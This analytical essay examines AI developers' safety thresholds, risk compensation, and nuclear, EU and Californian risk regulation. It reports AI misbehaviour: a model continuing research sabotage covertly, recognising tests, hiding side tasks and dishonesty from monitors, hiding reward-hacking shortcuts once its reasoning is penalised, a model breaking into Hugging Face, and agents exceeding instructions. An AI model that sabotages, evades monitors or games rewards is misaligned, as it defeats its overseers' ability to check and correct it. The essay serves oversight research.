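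On November 30 Anthropic announced three delays, which some news reports merged into one. It had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on these two decisions. Finally, the company had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

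The pause on releases is a good example of a poor safeguard result limiting exposure. The pretraining delay is harder to interpret, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it and cited no test result. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that if the pause were fake, someone would probably blow the whistle. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

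### Disputes over what the rules required

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that it was not ambiguous.

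OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it also said it had no robust way to test for this kind of independence. On its reading, a model could need the safeguards without OpenAI being able to tell. Six months later, when it had doubts about Astra, the company did the opposite and imposed restrictions before it was sure.

Google had a similar dispute the same month over an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". When asked whether it had published any, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further safety evaluations had shown the update was safe to release.

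The following week, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one. The framework's condition was about performance, and a gain of 53 percentage points seems clearly material. However, a better score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is more dangerous, and Google may well have tested the new model properly.

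xAI's limit on dishonesty was much more precise, but that did not prevent a dispute. A week after publishing the limit of just under 50% on the MASK benchmark, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts as an agent. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. One score just below a limit proves nothing, but researchers could look for an unusual number of such scores if more companies adopt numerical limits.

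Gallagher's employer, the Midas Project, looks for broken safety promises, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often companies follow their rules. They show that when a company and its critics disagree about what a rule means, the company's interpretation determines whether the model is released.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. The first version of the policy had allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 extended this exception to cases where any rival had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

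According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to commit to protecting the weights of more capable models from theft by governments, but now lists this as a recommendation for the whole industry.

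Anthropic also replaced its next threshold for AI research. A model crossed the old threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the company then had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A model crosses the new threshold if it can fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold. The company removed the old threshold at about the time its models were approaching it. The timing looks bad, but this is also when a company would be most likely to discover that a threshold was badly designed.

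The new policy did not weaken any safeguards already in use, so it had no immediate effect on exposure. Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: its tests were ambiguous, the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and its competitors did not have to follow the same rules.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had expected to see clearly when a model crossed one of its danger thresholds. It would then add safeguards and use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which it can't make a strong case that the risk is either low or high. Its models know enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that they are safe. But a model that answers questions about viruses correctly may still be of little use to a beginner trying to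 make one in a laboratory.

Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose that six of 75 beginners complete a laboratory task with a model's help, and four of another 75 complete it without the model. This result is consistent with the model making no difference, and also with it tripling a beginner's chance of success. A bigger trial would give a clearer answer but would probably take longer, and Anthropic says that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

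In May 2025, Anthropic wasn't sure whether its model was dangerous but added safeguards anyway, which was fairly easy to do. Safeguards for more capable models could be much harder or even impossible to implement. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic changed the rule when it expected to be unsure whether future models were dangerous and unable to implement the required safeguards.

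The ambiguity also weakened the company's case that others should act. A government is unlikely to restrict an industry because one company can't prove that its model is safe.

### A reason not to declare a threshold crossed

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities covered by its higher thresholds. If staff decided that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, the company might have to stop development while its competitors continued. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions.

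This pressure can affect people who are honest and care about safety. Suppose a company thinks that failing to recognize a dangerous model would be ten times as bad as adding an unnecessary classifier. If declaring the threshold crossed only means adding the classifier, the company should do so whenever it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the model is dangerous. If a declaration instead means a pause, and an unnecessary pause would be 30 times as bad as an unnecessary classifier, the company should wait until it is at least 75% sure, even though its values and evidence are the same.

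The general rule is that the company should declare the threshold crossed if

chance that the model is dangerous > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

A stricter penalty can therefore make a threshold less effective. This won't happen if missing the danger would be far worse than even a long pause, as it would be if the danger were human extinction. But a company that bears only part of the harm will give too little weight to missing a danger.

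German banks seem to have responded to a similar incentive, since their risk estimates were lower when those estimates determined how much capital they needed. The evidence about Anthropic is much weaker because it is mainly Karnofsky's account. He had a reason to emphasize the old policy's faults, since he was defending its replacement. But companies don't usually admit that their safety judgments were under commercial pressure, which makes his account more believable.

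If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should find it easier to report bad news now that doing so has fewer automatic consequences. The worse misalignment rating it published in August 2026 fits this prediction. But its models had also become more capable, so it might have published a worse rating under the old policy too.

Honest ratings are also less useful if no one holds back because of them. GovAI points out that a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk but defends a release won't provoke the same public reaction as a pause.

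### Whether one company can afford to stop

Anthropic's third argument is that risk depends on the whole industry. If it slowed down to add safeguards and its competitors didn't, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

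A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to show why an AI company might decide against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic stops and the others continue, the chance of disaster by its own estimate doubles from 20% to 40%.

As with marginal risk, every company can make this argument. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong, yet all five will keep going. The argument also assumes that one company's decision to continue doesn't make the others go faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that a leading company can get others to adopt better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

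In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard policies like Anthropic's once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the lost profit. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that one company's rules can't work while its rivals are free to ignore them, but concludes that outsiders should set the standards. Both arguments imply that voluntary promises to pause are unreliable.

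Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, first reacted negatively because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after looking at the new risk reports and safety roadmap. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it was better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow.

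They also thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that it could have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work or requiring its board to approve the release of highly capable models. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They argued that if competition is the main problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

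In November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The proposal resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to every company.

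The six-week delay announced in the same essay complicates the argument that one company can't stop without falling too far behind its competitors. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic didn't wait for a law before delaying. But six weeks is much shorter than the pause that the highest security standards might have required. OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn, so the delay put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage.

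### Employees' doubts about release

On November 24, six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

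OpenAI replied it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic is right about internal models. An unreleased OpenAI model still harmed outsiders when it broke into Hugging Face. Keeping a model internal greatly reduces the number of users, but staff may give it more freedom and access than any customer would. If companies respond to bad test results by releasing less and using their best models more themselves, part of the exposure moves inside the company, where it is harder for outsiders to see.

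The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not give test scores, so it is hard to tell how widespread these doubts are or how well supported. But the doubts suggest that some of the people closest to the tests are not reassured by them. Some researchers said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. If so, a good result on a test that relies on reading a model's reasoning should count for less as models improve.

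### How much the cases can establish

The table lists the cases in order and shows what happened to exposure.

| Case | Finding | Rule or standard | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low | ASL-3 safeguards above the threshold | Rose, with stronger safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | 71.9% dishonesty on MASK | Limit of just under 50% | Rose |
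| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High cyber ability | Misalignment safeguards, according to critics | Rose |
| Google's Deep Think, February 2026 | Large gain in reasoning | New evaluations after a material gain | Rose |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Hard to tell whether models had crossed thresholds | Promise to pause, with an exception | No immediate change |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Existing safeguards insufficient | Apparently no threshold that required a delay | Limited at first, then rose |
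| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Safeguards during development at Critical | Fell for some weeks, then rose |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agents exceeded instructions; GPT-6.1 Astra fell short | OpenAI's own judgment | Fell in training; Astra's use kept growing |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers fell short | Anthropic's own standard | Held down for new models |

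Only Anthropic, in May 2025, and OpenAI, in August 2026, clearly restricted themselves because a model might have crossed a written capability threshold. Both acted before they were certain that it had. In the other cases, companies held back because of incidents, weak safeguards or their general judgment, so a company with no thresholds might have done much the same.

With both Mythos and Astra, the company widened access once it thought its safeguards were good enough. This fits the idea that safeguards lead to more exposure, but it doesn't show how much of the safety gain the extra exposure cancelled. The new safeguards were a pure gain if Anthropic would have released Mythos in the summer of 2026 anyway, but if it would otherwise have kept the model restricted for another year, they also brought a year of extra exposure. Settling this would require a comparison group, such as a similar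 company with an equally capable model and no new safeguards, and none exists.

Counting the cases would also be misleading, because those most relevant to Karnofsky's argument are the least likely to become public. Companies have good reason to announce a pause, because it makes them look responsible. But if staff quietly decide that a model is just below a threshold, outsiders may never learn that the decision was close.

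Competition could explain many of the same decisions. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, as well as Anthropic's policy change, all happened in February 2026, when the three companies were releasing new models within weeks of one another. They may have interpreted or rewritten their rules generously because they feared falling behind. But their models were also improving quickly that month, so some of the rules may no longer have made sense. Barkett and colleagues' proposed test for drift would help little here, because both pressures were present at once.

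## Better alignment scores and wider use of AI agents

A developer that starts using a new model must decide how much work to give it and how closely to watch it. Good test results can influence these decisions even when no threshold is at stake. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as its best-aligned model to date and also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk.

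### What improved and what got worse

*Overview*, a page in a wiki on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. Prompt injection attacks almost never succeeded, compared with about 20% before. The wiki's page *Claude Mythos Preview* adds that the model cooperated with misuse less than half as often as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, without refusing more harmless requests.

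Some results were worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model a record of work in which an AI had already begun to sabotage research, then let the model continue the work. According to the system card, an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, stress that most of these attempts were covert.

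In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. To check for this, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. Cooperation with misuse rose modestly, but deception and power-seeking changed little. The scores therefore probably overstate the model's safety somewhat, but most of the improvement looks real.

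Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the table, harm equals failure rate × exposure × severity.

| Part of the formula | What changed | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Far fewer destructive actions in tests | Lower |
| Exposure inside Anthropic | Heavy use for coding, data generation and other agent work | Higher |
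| Exposure outside Anthropic | Access for only a few customers | Lower than with a general release |
| Severity | More skill at hacking, more access and less frequent human involvement | Higher |

The drop from 25% to 0.8% is about 31-fold. If the tests matched real use, exposure multiplied by severity would have to grow more than 31-fold to offset that drop. Anthropic doesn't publish the figures needed to check whether that happened.

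Anthropic instead based its rating on how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt was to succeed. It was only moderately confident that the model wouldn't try, and less confident than it had been about earlier models, partly because a more capable model is harder to assess. The higher rating therefore reflects more uncertainty as well as more danger, and doesn't show that total harm rose.

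Rare failures can still be numerous when a model is used heavily. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model was dishonest about its reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. If staff generated 100 million responses (an invented figure), there could be up to 200 such cases.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most dangerous parts of the mountain.

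Suppose the seasoned guide is half as likely as the novice to have a fatal accident on any given climb, and the novice leads only easy climbs, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident. If the seasoned guide leads only climbs on which the novice's chance would be 1 in 100, the seasoned guide's chance is 1 in 200, five times the novice's chance on the easy climbs.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili call the analogy faulty because clients can choose to avoid the mountain. They think people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. Many of the people an AI system could harm never agreed to use it, so the objection matters for whether the extra risk is reasonable, though it doesn't change the arithmetic.

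The comparison is also a poor illustration of risk compensation, because clients give the guide harder climbs on account of the guide's skill. Risk would rise in the same way if nobody had looked at the guide's safety record. It would be risk compensation if clients chose a harder climb because they had learned how careful the guide was.

### Whether the better results led to wider use

Anthropic comes close to saying that better alignment scores led it to use a model more widely. It writes that the model reached unprecedented levels of "reliability and alignment" in testing and early use, and that staff "accordingly have come to use it quite broadly". They often gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less frequently. No other developer's document covered so far links better behavior so directly to greater exposure to risk.

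But reliability is different from alignment. A model that finishes its tasks correctly is more useful, so staff would want to use it more even if its alignment had stayed the same. The system card also says that people can productively give more capable models greater autonomy, which creates "a natural incentive" to oversee them less closely.

The order of events also suggests that the model's ability led to wide use before its alignment results were at their best. Staff used early versions extensively before Anthropic had made some of its most effective changes to training, and those versions caused all the severe incidents the company saw. Anthropic admits it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally.

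Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model as an agent. The most concerning behavior appeared only afterwards, in real work, because a day was too short to test long tasks properly. A clean result from that review could have given staff more confidence than was justified.

People probably wanted to use Mythos mainly because of its ability, and the alignment results removed a reason to restrict it. Anthropic could test this by checking its records for how much access staff gave the early and final versions on similar tasks. The two versions presumably differed more in alignment than in ability, so if staff gave the final version much more access, better alignment is the more likely cause. The comparison would need to allow for staff getting used to the model, which could also lead them to give it more access.

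### When people stop checking

In its risk report, Anthropic also predicts a form of risk compensation. It argues that the model can't quietly undermine safety research, partly because nobody fully trusts it. Staff know the model writes vulnerable code and overstates its results, so they review its work. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes 100 serious errors a month and reviewers catch 90, so ten get through. A better model makes 20. If reviewers still caught 90%, two would get through. But reviewers who rarely find errors may start to skim, and if they catch only half, ten get through again. Less careful review would then have offset 100% of the expected reduction of eight errors, even though no one gave the model more work.

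This is still a forecast. In April, Anthropic said it did not trust Claude with any critical part of its research without human review.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's later documents show only part of the pattern. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures and had a profile similar to that of Mythos Preview, which the company still called its best-aligned model.

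Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the August change in the misalignment rating, from "very low" to "low", to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The new model had the strongest hacking abilities of any Anthropic had released, and its results on the company's standard safety tests were mixed compared with Mythos 5. A worse rating is less surprising alongside mixed scores than alongside the best scores to date.

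The April report warned that a much more capable model with similar behavior would probably pose more risk, so protections would have to improve faster to keep risk low. The August rating is consistent with that warning, although Anthropic gave a different reason for the rating.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much wider use contributed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August assessment for METR but worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions and they didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't check whether staff have started to supervise the models less.

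Public use has probably grown. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November at a lower price than Fable 5.1. A lower price encourages people to use a model more, but competition would give Anthropic a reason to cut prices regardless of its safety scores.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, often with the help of another model, to look for misconduct such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade without properly doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter a test so that its faulty program passes.

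Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too, so the model could earn less reward for writing about a shortcut as well as for taking one. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During training, the model's use of terms related to hacking, a measure of how openly it discussed shortcuts, fell by 61%. But features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in discussion.

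If the 26% increase reflects real shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The number of silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. A developer that trusted the 61% fall might let people use the model 2.6 times as much, expecting the same number of shortcuts as before, and would get about 3.2 times as many. The model had not become safer, so there was no safety gain for the extra use to offset.

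Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz argues more generally that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the methods they use to detect misbehavior, because doing so teaches the model to defeat those methods.

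*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents, as long as the training pressure was low. Keeping the monitor out of training therefore means giving up a possible early improvement. A developer could be tempted by that improvement and then have no reliable way to tell when the model had begun to hide things.

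Monitoring can also become less useful without anyone training against it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some changes in model design improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve their ability to control what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

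Developers may not notice the change at first. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, which nobody knew when the model came out because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

### Anthropic's precautions and errors

While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic made a mistake similar to Google's. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error allowed the code that assigned rewards to read the model's reasoning. These episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems.

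Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected Mythos, but thinks it may have made the model better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets. In one test, models try to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, whereas earlier models almost never succeeded. The error might have contributed to this increase, but so might Mythos's greater general ability. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 can't settle the question, because the error affected both models.

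The damage was probably smaller than in Google's run. Anthropic's reward code had access to the reasoning in a minority of episodes, and even then it did not necessarily penalize every mention of a shortcut.

Anthropic also worries that its alignment tests would become unreliable if it trained a model on them or kept adjusting the training until the results improved. The report calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law. To prevent it, Anthropic keeps public test questions out of the training data and doesn't build copies of its alignment tests for training.

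When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, staff write a small test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. They train the model on different material and keep the original monitoring and audits out of training as a separate check.

Monitoring isn't fully separate from training, because the monitors' findings still influence how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic judges the risk of Goodharting to be low, which seems reasonable for Mythos, since its most worrying behavior was discovered during real work rather than in the test suite. But if Anthropic repeats this process for many models, each may become a little better suited to the same audits.

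A good monitoring score can mislead even if nobody has trained a model against the monitor. Anthropic's improved monitor caught every transcript in a set of artificial examples of dangerous behavior, but roughly none of the attacks that used the best strategy a METR staff member found in three weeks of looking for weaknesses. Anthropic thinks Mythos would be unlikely to find such a strategy by itself. The perfect score is therefore reassuring only for models that can't find one, and a company that relied on it to give a more capable model greater freedom could be badly wrong.

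### The model that OpenAI did not monitor

A low estimate of danger can lead a company to take fewer precautions, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was not running its monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

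A company can make this mistake while acting sensibly on its estimate. Suppose monitoring a model costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if the model escaped. Monitoring is worth paying for if the chance of an escape is above 2%. A company that puts the chance at 0.5% will skip monitoring to save the $1 million, but if the true chance is 5%, it has accepted an expected loss of $2.5 million. The mistake can also last, because a company that isn't monitoring a model collects less evidence that its estimate was wrong.

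This was misplaced confidence rather than risk compensation, because the model had not become any safer. It is unclear whether the estimate came from test scores or from a general impression, so the case is stronger evidence about underestimating models than about the effect of scores. Monitoring might not have prevented the break-in. The system OpenAI announced in August aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which may be too late to stop a fast attack.

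Since August 7, OpenAI has also monitored Astra whenever the model uses tools. Under OpenAI's new rule for monitoring during training, staff no longer need to think a model is dangerous before they monitor it, but they still have to recognize when a new model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

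## How regulators rely on reported risk figures

US nuclear regulators let power plants make changes that raise risk if the calculated increase is small enough. For example, an operator that wants to test a backup pump less often can submit an estimate of how much this would raise the chance of an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) explains how the commission judges such requests. AI regulators have much less say over how much risk a company takes. The EU, California and New York have rules on reporting severe risks, but all of them let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

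### The limits on added nuclear risk

Core damage frequency is the estimated number of times a year that an accident would badly damage a reactor's fuel. Operators calculate it by listing the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut, and estimating how often each would happen and how likely the plant's safety systems are to fail. The commission's limits depend on the size of the increase in core damage frequency and, for larger increases, on the plant's total core damage frequency.

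| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Will the commission consider the change? |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Not normally |

A hundred reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, would average one core damage accident a century. The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that quickly release a lot of radioactive material.

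Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor's core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000 per year. Its backup pump develops a hidden fault once in 100 months on average, and staff discover the fault only at the next test. The pump is then out of order about 0.5% of the time with monthly tests, and about 1.5% of the time with a test every three months. If an emergency that only this pump can control happens once in 2,500 years, the extra 1% of downtime raises the core damage frequency by 4 in 1,000,000 per year. This increase falls in the middle row of the table, and the plant's total is low enough, so the commission would consider the request.

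If the plant's total were 12 in 100,000, the commission would normally refuse the request. But the operator could install an extra generator that cuts the total to 9 in 100,000 and then ask again. If the commission approved, the total would rise to 9.4, offsetting about 13% of the generator's benefit. The commission would then be permitting risk compensation, because the safety gain lets the operator take a risk that would otherwise have been refused.

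Small increases can also add up. The plant that started at 5 in 100,000 could make twelve changes like the one to its pump, nearly doubling its risk, before it reached the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The commission's guide therefore covers tracking cumulative changes.

Besides a low risk figure, approval requires that the change leave the plant with several independent layers of protection and sufficient safety margins, and that the operator monitor its effects. The commission describes the boundaries between the rows as "intentionally blurry" because the estimates are too uncertain to settle a decision alone. It chose to allow only small increases in risk, rather than let operators drop every precaution not needed for adequate protection, partly because new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry.

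### What the nuclear figures changed

The commission has applied the same approach to several kinds of routine safety work. Related guides explain how operators can use risk estimates to change how they test equipment, how they inspect pipes, and how long a plant can run while safety equipment is out of service.

Looser rules for one piece of equipment can make a plant safer overall by freeing staff to work on equipment that matters more. If one valve's failure would add 50 times as much risk as another's, staff who spend equal time on both would do better to shift some of that time to the more important valve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1995 policy was to use risk estimates to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and, where appropriate, to support new requirements. The first version of its guide (1998) mentions plans to focus inspections on the equipment that matters most for risk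 and to reassess plants with relatively high core damage frequencies. Directing effort toward the largest risks is a good reason to use the figures, but it doesn't establish that the plants became safer.

The accident record can't settle the question either. No US power reactor had a core damage accident in the 25 years after the commission introduced the guide, which is some 2,500 reactor-years across about 100 reactors. If the true rate was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of no such accidents in that period was about 78%, and it would still have been about 61% if looser rules had doubled the rate.

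A near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how a risk estimate can mislead a regulator. In late 2001, the commission's staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of December so workers could check for cracks around openings in the reactor's lid. The staff then let it run until mid-February, partly because they judged the added risk small under the guide's principles. Their estimate covered cracks, but when workers inspected the lid, they found a kind of corrosion it had not covered. Leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel and left only a thin lining to hold in the reactor's pressure.

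The commission acknowledges that analysts can't explicitly include some influences on risk in their models, such as how well an organization performs. A plant's calculated risk would be the same whether or not its managers listened to bad news. That gap can be serious. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, so that serious problems persisted while companies formally complied with the rules.

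The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is proposing a wholesale revision of its regulations under a presidential order, according to its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Its use of risk figures may therefore change.

It would be hard to copy this system for AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which plants have tested for decades. AI developers have no comparable record of how a new model might cause a catastrophe, so a legal limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would mostly test how well a company could defend its guesses.

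### The EU's code of practice

The EU uses numbers to decide which AI models need the most scrutiny. As Kierans and colleagues explain, its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Officials can also consider benchmark results and the number of business users, so a high capability score can bring a model under stricter rules.

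The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of these models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

A company that signs must write down and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must then identify the severe risks from its model, estimate each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. Under the next commitment, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the company decides whether to go ahead based on its own judgment that the risks are acceptable.

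The code doesn't set a common numerical limit. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that each company's risk tiers must be measurable and fixed in advance, which makes them harder to relax just before a release. A company can still update its framework if it records how and why. Anthropic gave detailed reasons when it dropped its promise to pause, and a similar explanation might satisfy this requirement.

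The EU's AI Office checks the company's work. It receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office also receives a report on each model before the company puts it on the market. The company decides first, but the AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that break its rules and tell them to restrict or withdraw a model.

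### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its own capability thresholds, and must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

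A bad test result has only the consequences set out in the company's own framework. If the company breaks that framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as large under the law. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

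California doesn't require an independent audit. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), another state law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. A company that expects a good audit to reduce its liability might take more risk, though the state doesn't have to publish its criteria for auditors until May 2027.

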